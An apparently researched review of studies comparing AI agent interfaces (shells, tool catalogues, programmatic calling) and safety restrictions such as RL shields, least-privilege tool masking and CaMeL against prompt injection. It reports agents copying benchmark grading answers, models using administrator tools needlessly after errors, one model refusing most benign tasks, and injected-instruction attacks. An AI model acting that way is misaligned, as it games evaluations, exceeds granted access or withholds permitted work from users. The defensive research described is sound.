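Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, compared a tool catalogue against a shell on office tasks, where a catalogue might be expected to do better than it does in programming. The first benchmark, TheAgentCompany, simulates a software company with a chat service, file storage, a code host, a project tracker and 17 coworkers played by a language model. Its 174 tasks include screening résumés against requirements a coworker posted in the chat. The second, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, such as reviewing contracts and valuing companies in spreadsheets.

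Two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, attempted every task with five interfaces. Three of these were the catalogue, programmatic tool calling and the shell. A fourth offered both shell and catalogue. In the fifth, the agent had a shell and a folder in which it could save tools it had written, for use in later tasks. The table shows the average score, which gives credit for partly finished work, and the average number of tokens per task:

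| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue only | 44.9% (945,000) | 45.3% (465,000) | 41.1% (397,000) | 39.8% (328,000) |
| Programmatic tool calling | 52.9% (406,000) | 45.1% (242,000) | 40.1% (337,000) | 37.8% (256,000) |
| Shell only | 69.4% (264,000) | 67.1% (377,000) | 48.5% (215,000) | 44.6% (176,000) |
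| Shell and catalogue | 67.2% (569,000) | 66.3% (508,000) | 47.2% (396,000) | 45.5% (257,000) |
| Shell and saved tools | 67.1% (249,000) | 66.4% (436,000) | 46.9% (237,000) | 45.9% (228,000) |

Agents with only a shell scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher than agents with only the catalogue on TheAgentCompany, and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on APEX-Agents. They also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens. Opus 4.8 fully completed 50.6% of TheAgentCompany tasks with the shell, compared with 24.1% with the catalogue, and the average cost per task was $0.37 instead of $1.20.

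The averages include many ties. Counting each model's attempt at each TheAgentCompany task separately gives 348 comparisons. The shell agent scored higher in 161, lower in 15, and the same in 172.

Giving the agent the catalogue as well as the shell did not detectably change scores on either benchmark, but it more than doubled Opus 4.8's token use on TheAgentCompany. Saved tools didn't raise scores either. Extra choices can make an agent less efficient, as can happen when options are added to primitive actions.

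### One call at a time, or too few functions

The programmatic agents make it possible to estimate how much of the shell's advantage comes from each of the catalogue's two limits. They had the same functions as the catalogue agents but could combine calls. On TheAgentCompany, the gap for Opus 4.8 divides as follows:

$$69.4 - 44.9 = \underbrace{(52.9 - 44.9)}_{\text{one call at a time: } 8.0} + \underbrace{(69.4 - 52.9)}_{\text{limited list: } 16.5}$$

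By this estimate, about a third of the loss comes from making calls one at a time and two thirds from the limited list. For GPT-5.5, the same subtraction gives −0.2 for single calls and 22.0 for the limited list, so the list accounts for the whole loss. On APEX-Agents, both models scored slightly lower with programmatic calling than with single calls.

The estimate probably overstates the effect of the fixed tool list. On TheAgentCompany, only 65% of the programs that agents wrote for programmatic calling ran successfully, compared with 92% of shell calls. Mak and colleagues suggest that coordinating several calls and handling failures inside one program is hard. If the models had been as practised at this as they are at using a shell, the programmatic agents might have scored higher, which would have made the estimated effect of the list smaller. On APEX-Agents, however, 86% of the programs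 ran successfully, and combining calls still did not raise scores.

Programmatic calling had a clearer effect on cost. It used fewer tokens than single calls in all four comparisons, and less than half as many for Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany. In these tests, the limited list was mainly responsible for unfinished work, while calling tools one at a time mainly added expense. Mak and colleagues recommend a shell where the company can isolate whatever the agent runs, and programmatic calling where security or compliance rules require a fixed list.

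### What the list leaves out

TheAgentCompany has no tool catalogue, so Mak and colleagues wrote one with 60 functions. It covers the operations the tasks require but not everything a shell can do. For example, six functions let the agent read, list and write files in its workspace, but none runs a program, so the agent can write code but not test it. That may be one reason the shell's advantage was greatest in software engineering. It was smallest in corporate law, where the work is mostly reading and writing documents.

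The tools that agents wrote for themselves also hint at what the catalogue was missing. On TheAgentCompany, the ones they used most did the same jobs as catalogue functions, such as fetching files from storage or reading chat messages. But the agents also wrote tools with no direct counterpart, including one that recognises text in scanned PDFs and one that creates OpenDocument files.

A more complete catalogue would therefore have reduced the gap, but nobody knows by how much. The designer could close most of the gap by adding a function that runs any program, but that would effectively turn the catalogue into a shell.

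Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Tools*, argue that no fixed library of functions can be complete for science, because new research calls for calculations that nobody has needed before. Their agent breaks a problem into steps and looks for a suitable function for each. If it finds none, it writes one, tests it and adds it to the library. The stated goal is to maximize the number of problems solved minus a penalty for each function in the library, because a long library has drawbacks. Letting the agent add functions removes the limit that a fixed list puts on its capability, but it also means that the designer no longer decides in advance what the agent can do.

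A fixed tool list can exclude unwanted actions as well as useful ones. During development, some of Mak and colleagues' shell agents downloaded the benchmark's grading scripts from the internet and copied the answers. Others read the files that defined the simulated coworkers instead of asking the coworkers. The researchers blocked both shortcuts before the runs they report. An open command line lets an agent extract text from an unusual file, but it also lets the agent cheat, and the designer has to find and block each way of cheating individually.

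### A list that covers the questions

Researchers get the opposite result when they build the tasks around the catalogue. In *InData*, K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) wanted to let models analyse sensitive data without seeing the raw records or running their own code. They created 100 functions for simple operations on tables, such as filtering rows or taking an average, then instructed a language model to write questions answerable with those functions alone. Hard questions typically took about 16 calls, and the agent could make only one at a time.

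The strongest model tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, answered 94.0% of the hard questions correctly when it could write Python code and 69.6% when it had to call functions. This comparison favours code because the test included only questions for which at least four of five models had written working programs that all gave the same answer.

The results also give a rough split between ceiling loss and the model's own mistakes. The researchers gave gpt-oss-120b and a second model a correct Python solution as a hint and had them answer using the functions. At least one of the models succeeded on 85.1% of the hard questions, so the functions were enough for at least that share. Without hints, gpt-oss-120b got 30.4% of the hard questions wrong. Missing functions can explain at most 14.9 percentage points of that, and at least 15.5 points come from the difficulty of assembling a long chain of calls.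 In 15% of its attempts at hard questions, the model was still working when it reached the limit of 40 turns.

The main problem in TheAgentCompany was probably the tool list itself, whereas in InData at least half of the shortfall came from agents' difficulty using it. A company can't tell from either result which problem its own tool list would have, but it can check by looking at failed tasks. If agents stop because no function does what they need, a longer list or a shell would help. If they lose track during long sequences of calls, letting them combine calls is more promising and doesn't give them access to anything new.

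### The same actions in a different format

A catalogue call also looks different from a shell command, and models might simply be better at writing commands. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, tested this by offering the same actions in two formats. In one, the model called named tools with structured inputs, following a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. In the other, it typed commands with text arguments. The same software checked and carried out the actions in both formats. The model could type only the commands on a list, so it didn't have a real shell.

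Six models used both formats, commands and named tools, in three text environments: household chores, online shopping and science experiments. Scores were higher with commands in 10 of the 18 comparisons and with named tools in the other 8. Some differences were large. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, scored 56.7% on household chores with commands and 20.1% with named tools, but its shopping score was higher with named tools (64.4%) than with commands (59.5%).

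Neither format was better overall, so format alone probably doesn't explain the shell's consistent advantage on office tasks. Format can still matter a great deal for a particular model and task. Shi and colleagues compared 2,004 pairs of runs that began from the same situation and found that 94.3% diverged, usually near the beginning. In most of the diverging pairs, the model chose a different action rather than writing the same action differently.

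Some of the loss was avoidable. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash first choose an action and then write it in the required format. If the model made a formatting error, it could fix the error but not change the action. Scores rose by 0.8 to 9.0 points in all six combinations of environment and format. An agent that fails with a catalogue may therefore have chosen the right action but failed to express it in the required format.

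### Getting the same result every time

Xu and colleagues also held the agent's capabilities nearly constant, but measured consistency as well as success. Three models each tried to fix 65 software bugs ten times with each of six interfaces, for 11,700 runs in total. One interface offered only a shell. Another, called Atomic, added simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files. A third had the model write Python code, and the others added a search assistant or a place to take notes.

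For any given model, the share of bugs fixed was similar with all six interfaces, whereas the gap in TheAgentCompany was more than 20 points. The results probably differ because none of these six interfaces took away anything the agent needed. At least for fixing bugs, average success seems to depend much less on how a designer presents a set of actions than on which actions it contains.

Consistency is a separate matter. An agent that always fixes half the bugs and never fixes the rest has the same average as one that fixes every bug half the time. But the chance that nine attempts at a randomly chosen bug all succeed is 50% for the first agent and 0.2% for the second. Xu and colleagues estimate this chance for each bug from the number of successes $c$ in $n$ attempts:

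$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With ten attempts and $k = 9$, a bug counts as 1 if every attempt succeeded, 0.1 if nine did, and 0 otherwise.

| Model | Shell only | Shell and simple tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.020 | 0.094 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.266 | 0.280 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.252 | 0.283 |

The simple tools made the weakest model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, 4.7 times as consistent by this measure. The ratio is large partly because the starting point was so low. The change amounts to an increase of about five, out of 65, in the number of bugs the model fixed nearly every time. In a repeat test with 30 attempts per bug, the figure rose from 0.027 to 0.087, a factor of 3.2. The improvement for Kimi K2.5 was small but also held up with 30 attempts.

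Fewer errors probably explain the difference. With only a shell, Qwen3-Coder-30B averaged 1.64 edits that broke the program and 0.96 commands with faulty syntax per run. With the simple tools, these averages fell to 0.19 and 0.01. Calls aimed at the wrong target, such as a file that didn't exist, rose from 0.52 to 0.97, perhaps because the tools reported mistakes that the shell had not. The two stronger models made few errors even with only the shell.

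Consistency also makes an agent easier to predict, which is part of controllability. Someone who has seen Qwen3-Coder-30B fix a bug with the simple tools has more reason to expect it to succeed again, and its repeated fixes also became more alike. The agent became more consistent without giving up capability, but it also kept its shell, so the gain didn't come from a restriction. Xu and colleagues didn't test the simple tools on their own.

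The Python interface was the most efficient for all three models. They could do more in each step, so they needed up to 41.6% fewer steps and up to 56.3% fewer tokens than with a shell. But it didn't make any of them more consistent, and Qwen3-Coder-30B's consistency figure fell from 0.020 to 0.002.

### Weaker and stronger models

The simple tools also reduced the number of tokens Qwen3-Coder-30B read by 32% but raised it by 20% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a shell, the stronger models often combined several operations in one command, but with the simple tools they split the work into more steps. Qwen3-Coder-30B had mostly run one operation at a time even in the shell.

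Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, found that the success rate can depend on the model too. They compared a shell alone with a shell plus seven tools for handling files, searching and fetching web pages. The models were three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron 3, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral Medium 3.5, which has 128 billion. One benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 bugs in Python software. The other, Terminal-Bench, has 89 tasks that agents carry out on a command line. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed:

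| Model | SWE-bench Verified, shell and tools | SWE-bench Verified, shell only | Terminal-Bench, shell and tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron 3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The tools helped the smallest Nemotron model most and slightly held back the largest. With only a shell, the smallest model kept calling tools it had learned in training but no longer had, and 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs ended that way. The largest model in that setup wrote more code at a time and corrected it less often, which cut its cost per bug from $2.33 to $1.11.

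Mistral Medium 3.5's results don't fit a simple rule about model size. Without the tools, it did much worse at fixing bugs, with a third of its runs ending before it had edited any file, but it did better on Terminal-Bench. When it could choose between the tools and the shell, it used the shell for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench, compared with 40% when fixing bugs. Performance seems to depend on whether the interface matches how the model has learned to work on that kind of task.

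Fan and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, so the differences for the two strongest models on Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks could be due to chance. The comparison also changed several things at once. For example, the editing tool automatically checked Python files for errors, and agents with only a shell lost that check.

As in the bug-fixing experiments of 2024, the tools were added to a shell. Both versions of the agent could in principle reach the same results, so the differences reflect how well each model uses the tools available to it, and they resemble learning loss more than ceiling loss. A designer who fits an interface to one model should therefore test it again after switching to another, because tools that help a weak model can slow down its successor.

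InData is closer to a test of restriction, because its agents had no shell. K and colleagues compared agents that had all 100 functions with agents that had only those needed for each question. The shorter list helped small models on easy questions: xLAM-1B (1 billion parameters) rose from 11.1% to 42.8%, and Hermes (7 billion) from 0% to 43.0%. On hard questions, the same models still failed almost every time.

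Large models did better on easy and medium questions with the full list of functions than with the short one. On easy questions, gpt-oss-120b answered 98.3% correctly with the full list and 92.0% with the short one. On hard questions, the full list raised the scores of two of the four large models by 4.6 and 7.3 percentage points and made little difference to the other two. The short list contained only the functions from one known solution, so a model that started on a different solution could lack functions it needed. Alternative solutions were less useful to a small model that would have struggled to choose among 100 functions.

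### Lists that are too long

In practice, a designer can't supply exactly the right tools without already knowing the solution. Many systems instead use a search program to rank the tools by how well they match the user's request, then show the model the top five or ten. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) estimate that a tool description takes about 200 tokens, so a full list of 100 tools would take 20,000 before the model reads the request. They also cite earlier studies in which models chose the wrong tool more often as lists grew or came to contain more tools with similar meanings.

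Repantis and colleagues trained a small program to decide how many tools to show for each request. It goes down the ranked list and stops when it judges that the right tool is probably included. If it shows $K$ of $N$ tools and the right one is among them, its reward is

$$\log_2 \frac{N}{K}$$

and otherwise the reward is zero. With 500 tools, success with a list of 3 earns about 7.4, while success with a list of 100 earns only 2.3, because a random selection of 100 would often include the right tool as well.

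From a collection of 370 functions, the program showed the model about 7 on average, and these included the right one 90.3% of the time. Always showing 50 would have raised this only to 90.8%. Shorter lists also helped the model choose, since even a few irrelevant tools can lead a recent, capable model to pick the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time from lists of varying length and 87.1% of the time when it always saw five. The difference was greater, 76.8% against 60.9%, when the search program had included the right tool but hadn't ranked it first.

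A shortlist works like a mask that changes with each request, and like other masks based on a guess, it can hide the right tool. In a test based on a larger collection of 3,251 tools, always showing the search program's top five included the right one in 64.7% of cases, slightly more often than the trained program's 61.9%. But when the search program had ranked the right tool between sixth and twentieth, the fixed list never included it, and the trained program included it only 16.7% of the time. When the right tool was left out, the model couldn't choose it, however capable it was. A designer can limit this loss by letting the agent search the full catalogue when nothing on the shortlist fits, though this adds a step.

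## What safety restrictions cost in completed work

The tool lists compared so far differed mainly in how well they helped agents work. A safety restriction is meant to prevent a particular kind of harm, so a fair test has to report both how much harm and how much work it prevents. Researchers have built such restrictions for agents that learn by trial and error and for language-model agents. The guarantees vary, as do the conditions under which they hold.

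### A limit on average harm

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the agent a second score. Besides a reward $R$, each step has a cost $C$, which might be 1 when the robot hits someone and 0 otherwise. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_{t+1}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t C_{t+1}\right] \le d$$

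Suppose the robot can go through the lobby, where its average return is 0.9 and it collides on one trip in ten, or along a back corridor, where its return is 0.6 and it never collides. If the limit is 0.02 collisions per trip, the best policy is to use the lobby on a fifth of trips. The average return is then 0.66, a ceiling loss of 0.24. Moving ten trips from the lobby to the corridor avoids one collision and lowers the total return by 3. Many algorithms estimate this loss per avoided collision during training and subtract it from the reward whenever a collision happens.

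The limit applies to an average, so this robot still hits someone about once every fifty trips. It also doesn't apply while the robot is learning. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) explains that an agent under such a soft constraint can try any action, and that it usually settles on a safer policy but isn't guaranteed to. The advantage is that the designer doesn't need a model of the environment, because the agent learns from experience what causes harm. The paper says these methods can be useful where unsafe actions do no major damage.

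### Checking each action with a shield

A shield is a program that checks the agent's actions against a model of the environment and stops the dangerous ones. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the chance that it eventually leads to disaster, even if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, P_{\min}(s')$$

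Here $P_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest chance of disaster that any policy can achieve from state $s'$. Suppose the robot is rolling along the edge of a staircase, and each step has a one in ten chance of sending it over the edge. If it otherwise lands on a safe square, the risk of the step is 0.1. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 blocks that step, so the robot has to keep further from the stairs.

The shield can mask dangerous actions before the agent chooses, or replace a dangerous choice afterward. If every available action exceeds the risk threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's mask allows only the least risky ones.

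A low risk threshold for each action doesn't ensure a low risk for the whole trip. A shield with a threshold of 0.01 would let the robot take 100 steps that each have a 1% chance of immediate disaster, but the chance of at least one disaster would be $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. A threshold of zero avoids this problem but may keep the robot out of most of the building.

Krasowski and colleagues survey methods that guarantee no safety violations, even during training. These methods allow an action only if a program can prove it safe, so they block every unsafe action but may also block safe ones. The proof requires a model that covers everything the real system might do. If a designer is unsure how far a robot's wheels slip, the designer has to assume the worst case. The robot then loses some safe routes because the program can't prove them safe, which is one source of ceiling loss.

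Designers often also limit what a safety guarantee covers. In driving, for example, they may exclude collisions that another driver made unavoidable.

### Return and violations side by side

Krasowski and colleagues tested three ways of enforcing such a guarantee on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a small drone. One method replaced an unsafe action with a random safe one, another changed it to the nearest safe one, and the third masked unsafe actions in advance. They used five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. All three methods prevented every violation. Replacement performed best on average, and agents did better still when they lost some reward each time the safety program intervened.

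Pranger and Könighofer compared agents with and without a shield in two small grid worlds, with five runs per condition. In the first, the agent crossed slippery ground next to lava. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling in. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell. The agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

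In the second world, an opponent patrolled the grid, and the shield allowed only actions with zero risk of capture. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The opponent kept catching the unshielded agent, whose reward stayed low.

In both worlds the shield made the agent safer without lowering its return, and in the second it made the agent much more capable. There are two likely reasons. The reward already penalised the harm that the shield prevented, so avoiding that harm was part of the task. The shield also gave the agent knowledge that the agent it was compared with had to learn by trial and error. That knowledge was exact because the software generated both the shield's model and the game from the same description.

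A real building has no such description. Pranger and Könighofer say that creating a model can take considerable effort, and their tool works only for small state spaces. Krasowski and colleagues report that one well-known method for calculating safe states becomes impractical with more than four state variables. The drawback of a shield may therefore be that it takes work to build and cannot be built for some settings, rather than that it lowers scores on tasks where it works.

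### Showing only the tools a step needs

Nobody has a model of everything that could follow from an email, so language-model agents need other kinds of restriction. Many of these protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The agent may then follow them instead of the user's instructions.

Least privilege limits what such an attack can achieve. If the software prevents an agent that summarises emails from sending them, a hidden instruction cannot make it send one.

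*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) applies the principle at every step of a task. Each tool is labelled with what it needs, what it produces and how risky it is. The system plans a sequence of tools to reach the user's goal and shows the agent only the next one. A risky tool stays hidden until a trusted step has authorised its use. For example, the tool for sending email appears only after the software has confirmed the recipient.

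They tested this on 182 simulated office tasks with a library of 100 tools. The agent was a simple program that obeyed every injected instruction if it could see the tool it needed, which is the worst case for a defence:

| Tools the agent could see | Risky tools visible per step | Injected actions carried out | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
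| Every tool that could run at that moment | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| The next tool on the route | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| The next tool, with risk and authorisation checks | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

The keyword list hid about 90% of the risky tools but didn't stop any attacks, because the tool the attacker wanted was still visible.

Seven language models then replaced the simple program. The checks lowered the rate of injected actions from 25% to 0% for every model, and the models still completed every task that required an authorised risky action. With the checks, they used about 17% more tokens, partly because authorisation can take an extra step. The rates were identical across seven very different models, which suggests that the short lists left them little choice.

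The system completed fewer tasks when it was set to be less cautious. It scores each route by its number of steps plus a penalty for risk, and chooses the route with the lowest score. A high-risk step adds a penalty of $4\lambda$, where the weight $\lambda$ sets how cautious the system is. A one-step dangerous shortcut scores $1 + 4\lambda$, and a safe route of four steps scores 4. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the shortcut scores 3, so the system chooses it, but the authorisation check then blocks it and the task fails. With $\lambda = 2$, the shortcut scores 9 and the system takes the safe route. In the tests, the system completed 89% of tasks at the lower setting and 100% at the higher one.

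These tasks suited the method because every tool had a correct description and every legitimate action had a way to obtain authorisation. When no trusted step can authorise an action, the system blocks it and asks for outside help. The protection fails if an attacker can forge an authorisation, and it doesn't cover mistakes with a tool the agent is allowed to use, such as sending the right person the wrong file.

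### When a weaker tool would do

Withholding powerful tools would matter less if agents used them only when they needed to. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with three ordinary tools and three powerful ones, and any one of the six is enough to complete it. In one task, the agent can enrol a student in a biology course by submitting an ordinary enrolment or by using an administrator's function that skips all the checks.

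Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Temporary failures made the problem worse. Each ordinary tool returned an error on its first use, such as a notice that the service was briefly unavailable, and worked on the second. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, but it switched to a powerful tool in 13 more after one ordinary tool failed and in another 35 after two failed. Retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. An agent that avoids powerful tools when ordinary ones work may therefore use them during an outage.

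Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its unnecessary use of powerful tools. The training cut one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but that model's unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Written instructions to prefer weaker tools reduced unnecessary use, though less after failures.

Yang and colleagues got better results by training models on this choice directly. They first showed the models examples of good decisions, then used reinforcement learning, in which a run earned 1 point for finishing the task with ordinary tools and lost 1 for using a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Unnecessary use of powerful tools fell from 64.9% to 27.0% for Qwen3-8B. Its score on a set of maths problems fell from 95.95% to 95.00%, and its general knowledge and tool selection barely changed. The smaller Qwen3-4B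 lost about three points on tool selection.

The trained models became more controllable with little loss of capability, but they still used a powerful tool unnecessarily in at least 19% of tasks. Training and the test also used the same pattern of failures, an error followed by success, so the models may have learned mainly that retrying works. The benchmark doesn't show how the models would behave if an ordinary tool stayed broken and the powerful one was the right choice.

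### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Some tasks require both a risky tool and text from strangers, so the tool can't simply be hidden from the agent. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead prevents the text from changing which steps the agent takes. Suppose a user asks an accounting agent to send Julie a summary of an invoice. One language model receives only this request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that fetches the invoice, has it summarised and sends the summary to Julie. A second model reads the invoice and writes the summary, but it has no tools. If the invoice contains the words "forward all invoices to this address", the second model may treat them as an instruction, but the program has no step that forwards invoices.

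According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), this guarantees that the agent calls only functions it chose before reading any untrusted text, as long as the second model has no control over the plan. The text can still corrupt data, for example by changing an account number. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each piece of data came from, so the designer can add rules, such as one that blocks payments to an account number taken from an email.

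*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in a standard test, *AgentDojo* (2024), while completing a comparable share of tasks. AgentDojo has 97 tasks involving office work, banking, travel and the chat service Slack.

Newer tests have found higher costs. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, divided the work in AgentDojo among several agents and compared their results with and without CaMeL. They measured completion on the 97 tasks without attacks and the attackers' success in 949 attacked runs per model:

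| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

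Claude Fable 5 refused more than half the tasks, perhaps because they resembled attacks, so its scores are low. On the tasks it didn't refuse, completion fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs a second file can fetch that one too. With CaMeL, the program must already include that step. Stronger models lost less on this benchmark, probably because they anticipate more of what might happen, but no model can plan a task like "do what my landlord's email asks" without reading the email.

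The few remaining attacks succeeded when one agent passed text from a web page or file to another as part of an instruction, which the second agent then trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by sending instructions and data separately. No attack succeeded after that, but the completion rate fell further, to 66.0% for GPT-5.5 and 24.7% for GPT-4.1.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026), another recent comparison, is less favourable to restrictions. On a set of new test cases, CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which searches incoming text for malicious instructions, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. However, PromptArmor is not guaranteed to catch every attack, and an attacker who studies it may find wording that gets past it.

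*INFUSE* (2026) tested Progent, a system that applies privilege rules to tool calls. Progent reduced task completion by 64% to 75% relative to its original level on three of four models, without measurably improving security. A simplified version of CaMeL's data rules reduced task completion less but left the attack rate about the same. A restriction can make an agent less capable without making it safer if it blocks actions the user needs and allows the ones the attacker uses.

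### Attacks avoided for each task lost

The results for GPT-4.1 can be turned into a rate of exchange, like the price of a collision. CaMeL lowered the attackers' success by 35.6 percentage points and task completion by 40.3. If $p$ is the share of tasks in which the agent comes across an attack, and CaMeL causes the same loss of work whether or not there is one, then

$$\frac{\text{attacks avoided}}{\text{tasks lost}} = \frac{p\,(36.1 - 0.5)}{78.4 - 38.1} \approx 0.88\,p$$

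If every task involved an attack, CaMeL would prevent about nine successful attacks for every ten tasks lost. If only one task in a hundred involved an attack, it would prevent one successful attack for every 113 tasks lost. In the second case, CaMeL is worth using only if a successful attack does more than 113 times as much damage as an unfinished task, which may be true of an agent that can empty a bank account but is unlikely for one that books meeting rooms.

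For GPT-5.5 the same calculation gives zero, because none of the attacks worked even without CaMeL. The model may still be vulnerable. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that a large public competition found successful attacks on every leading model it tested. If attackers found a method that worked on GPT-5.5 10% of the time and CaMeL blocked it completely, the rate would rise to $0.75\,p$. A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks can't measure the value of a guarantee against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

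### Tasks that need the forbidden action

The number of tasks lost depends just as much on the choice of tasks. Let $L$ be the loss on tasks that never need the forbidden action, $q$ the share of real tasks that do need it, and $S$ the success rate of an unrestricted agent on those. The restricted agent fails all of them, so the full loss is

$$(1-q)\,L + q\,S$$

A test that leaves these tasks out measures only $L$, which is too low whenever $S$ is greater than $L$. ToolPrivBench, for example, is designed so that a weaker tool is always sufficient, so a designer could remove every powerful tool without losing any tasks.

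The same applies to the data-analysis test by K and colleagues. The best model scored 24.4 points lower on hard questions with the fixed list of functions than with Python, even though the questions suited the list. Suppose that a tenth of a company's real questions need a calculation missing from the list, and that an agent writing its own code would get 94% of those right too. The loss would then be $0.9 \times 24.4 + 0.1 \times 94$, or about 31 points.

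In some of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and act on what it says, so untrusted text has to influence an important action. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks three times with each of two models. Without rules about where data may go, the agents completed 69% of the runs, and 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. With the rules, no attacks succeeded, but completion fell to 37.5%. Sixteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but another system, TypeGuard, had a similar drop in completed Slack tasks, from 15 of 21 to 8. Its developers observed that many of the tasks required data flows that no secure policy would allow, and suggested asking the user to confirm them.

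Garby and colleagues built an agent that can mark particular pieces of untrusted data as acceptable for a particular use. It makes these exceptions while planning, before it reads any outside text. It completed 65% to 75% of the banking runs, depending on the model, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. On the two models tested without the exceptions, completion was 10 to 12 percentage points lower.

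Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to make the payment described in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Removing the exception stopped the attack, but it also prevented the agent from paying a genuine bill from a file.

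## Whether restrictions make an agent easier to supervise

Klissarov and colleagues suggest that people could follow and correct a robot's plan more easily at the level of "reach the stairs" than at the level of primitive actions, such as the forces a walking robot applies at its joints. Someone watching those forces would have little idea where the robot was going, but could easily follow "descend to the first floor". If they are right, replacing primitive actions with skills like these could improve controllability even where it lowers the best result the agent can reach.

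They also warn that not every hierarchical method produces behaviour people can interpret. A designer can name a skill after its purpose, but an option that an agent learns itself has no name. *Iterative Option Discovery for Planning, by Planning* (2023) examined five options that an agent had learned in a maze task and found that they were clearly different from one another but not easy to interpret.

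### Keystrokes and skills

Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, tested whether people reason better about skills than about primitive actions. They used a small game in which the hero must defeat a monster, pick up a key and leave through a door. One group of 41 people read descriptions of the agent's keystrokes, and another group of 43 read descriptions of six skills, such as defeating the monster when standing next to it. Everyone then saw five pairs of pictures and, for each pair, chose from five possible answers the sequence that would take the agent from the first picture to the second. The skills group answered each question faster and gave more correct answers.

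Part of the reason may be that a sequence of skills is shorter, so there is less to trace. The questions also asked only how the agent could reach a given situation, but a supervisor often needs to know which situation the agent would choose to bring about.

The agent had the same actions in both groups, because the program that worked out the skills only observed and queried it. The benefit therefore came from a better description, not from a restriction, and a designer might get it without lowering the agent's maximum performance. But the description has to be accurate, and the program's guarantees apply only where every action has a predictable result and the agent can see the whole state. Most buildings don't meet those conditions.

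### What a command reveals

For language-model agents, the comparable question is whether a person can judge a named tool call better than a shell command. Simple tools can make an agent's results more consistent, but that doesn't show whether a reviewer can spot a bad call. A direct test would show reviewers the same action in both forms. The closest evidence is about how much information each form gives.

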